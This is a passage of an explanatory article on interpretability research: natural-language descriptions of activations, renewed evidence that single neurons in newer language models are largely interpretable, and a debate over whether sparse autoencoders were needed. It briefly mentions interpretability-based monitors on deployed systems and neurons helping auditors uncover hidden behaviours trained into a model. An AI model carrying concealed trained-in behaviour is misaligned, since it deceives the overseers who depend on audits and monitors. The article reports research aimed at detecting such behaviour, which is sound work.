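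A model can describe activations in full sentences, which are easier to read than lists of words but also easier to believe when they are wrong. The model may invent a plausible thought, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to the description. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

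### A second look at neurons

In October and November 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, and researchers at Anthropic questioned the original reason for building SAEs. The field had turned away from single neurons because they seemed too mixed to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small one-layer model in which the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it. An OpenAI project from the same year as that paper found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

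Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, reports very different figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and extended from it to others. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

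These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity a researcher ignores. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give some grounds for ignoring weak activity in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a related model ran, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, although a small average rise could hide more serious damage to a particular ability.

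Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. With the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because even the description "Colorado" would exclude most random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron, then used its description to simulate its activity, which restored 73% of the lost performance that could be restored. Heap and colleagues had shown that features of a random network can have accurate descriptions. But a random network cannot predict text, so it has no performance to restore. The harder test is therefore much better evidence that a description captures something the model uses. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

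At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute instead of only what activates them. A neuron adds the same list of numbers, *w*, to the model's activations every time, multiplied by its own activation, *a*:

*contribution = a × w*

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Its inputs mix computing with religion, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their standard is looser than Cammarata's, because a neuron that does unrelated things at different times can still pass.

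*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

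### Did SAEs answer a misjudged need?

The case against the SAE effort is that researchers spent years building a tool to untangle neurons that were mostly not tangled. Cammarata's example comes from *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that compared interpretability to microscopy. *Zoom In* described a car feature that appeared to spread into dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron recovers it and knows of no other published circuit that fits the original interpretation. This may be a case of what Boyden and Marblestone had warned neuroscientists about, which was scaling up technology for the wrong level.

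In defence of the effort, the early networks were harder to read. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image network in that essay, with newer design features but the same size and training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also blames weak tools for part of the original confusion. Researchers in 2023 didn't have today's language models to study or AI agents to run experiments on thousands of neurons, and it was reasonable for them to try something else after getting low scores.

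Readable neurons also do not make SAEs redundant. Researchers often train SAEs on the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. This total combines contributions from many neurons and attention heads, so researchers still need a way to separate them. Anthropic's researchers continue to develop SAEs, which Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) call "a valuable tool". Cammarata presents the new view of neurons as a working hypothesis, based partly on preliminary audits.

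The defence justifies trying SAEs better than it justifies how much work the field put into them before testing them on practical tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Where the two perform equally well, neurons have the clear advantage that they come with the model and need no further training, which matters when developers replace models every few months. Including neurons in every practical test of an SAE would have been an easy way to find out where the field needed a new tool.
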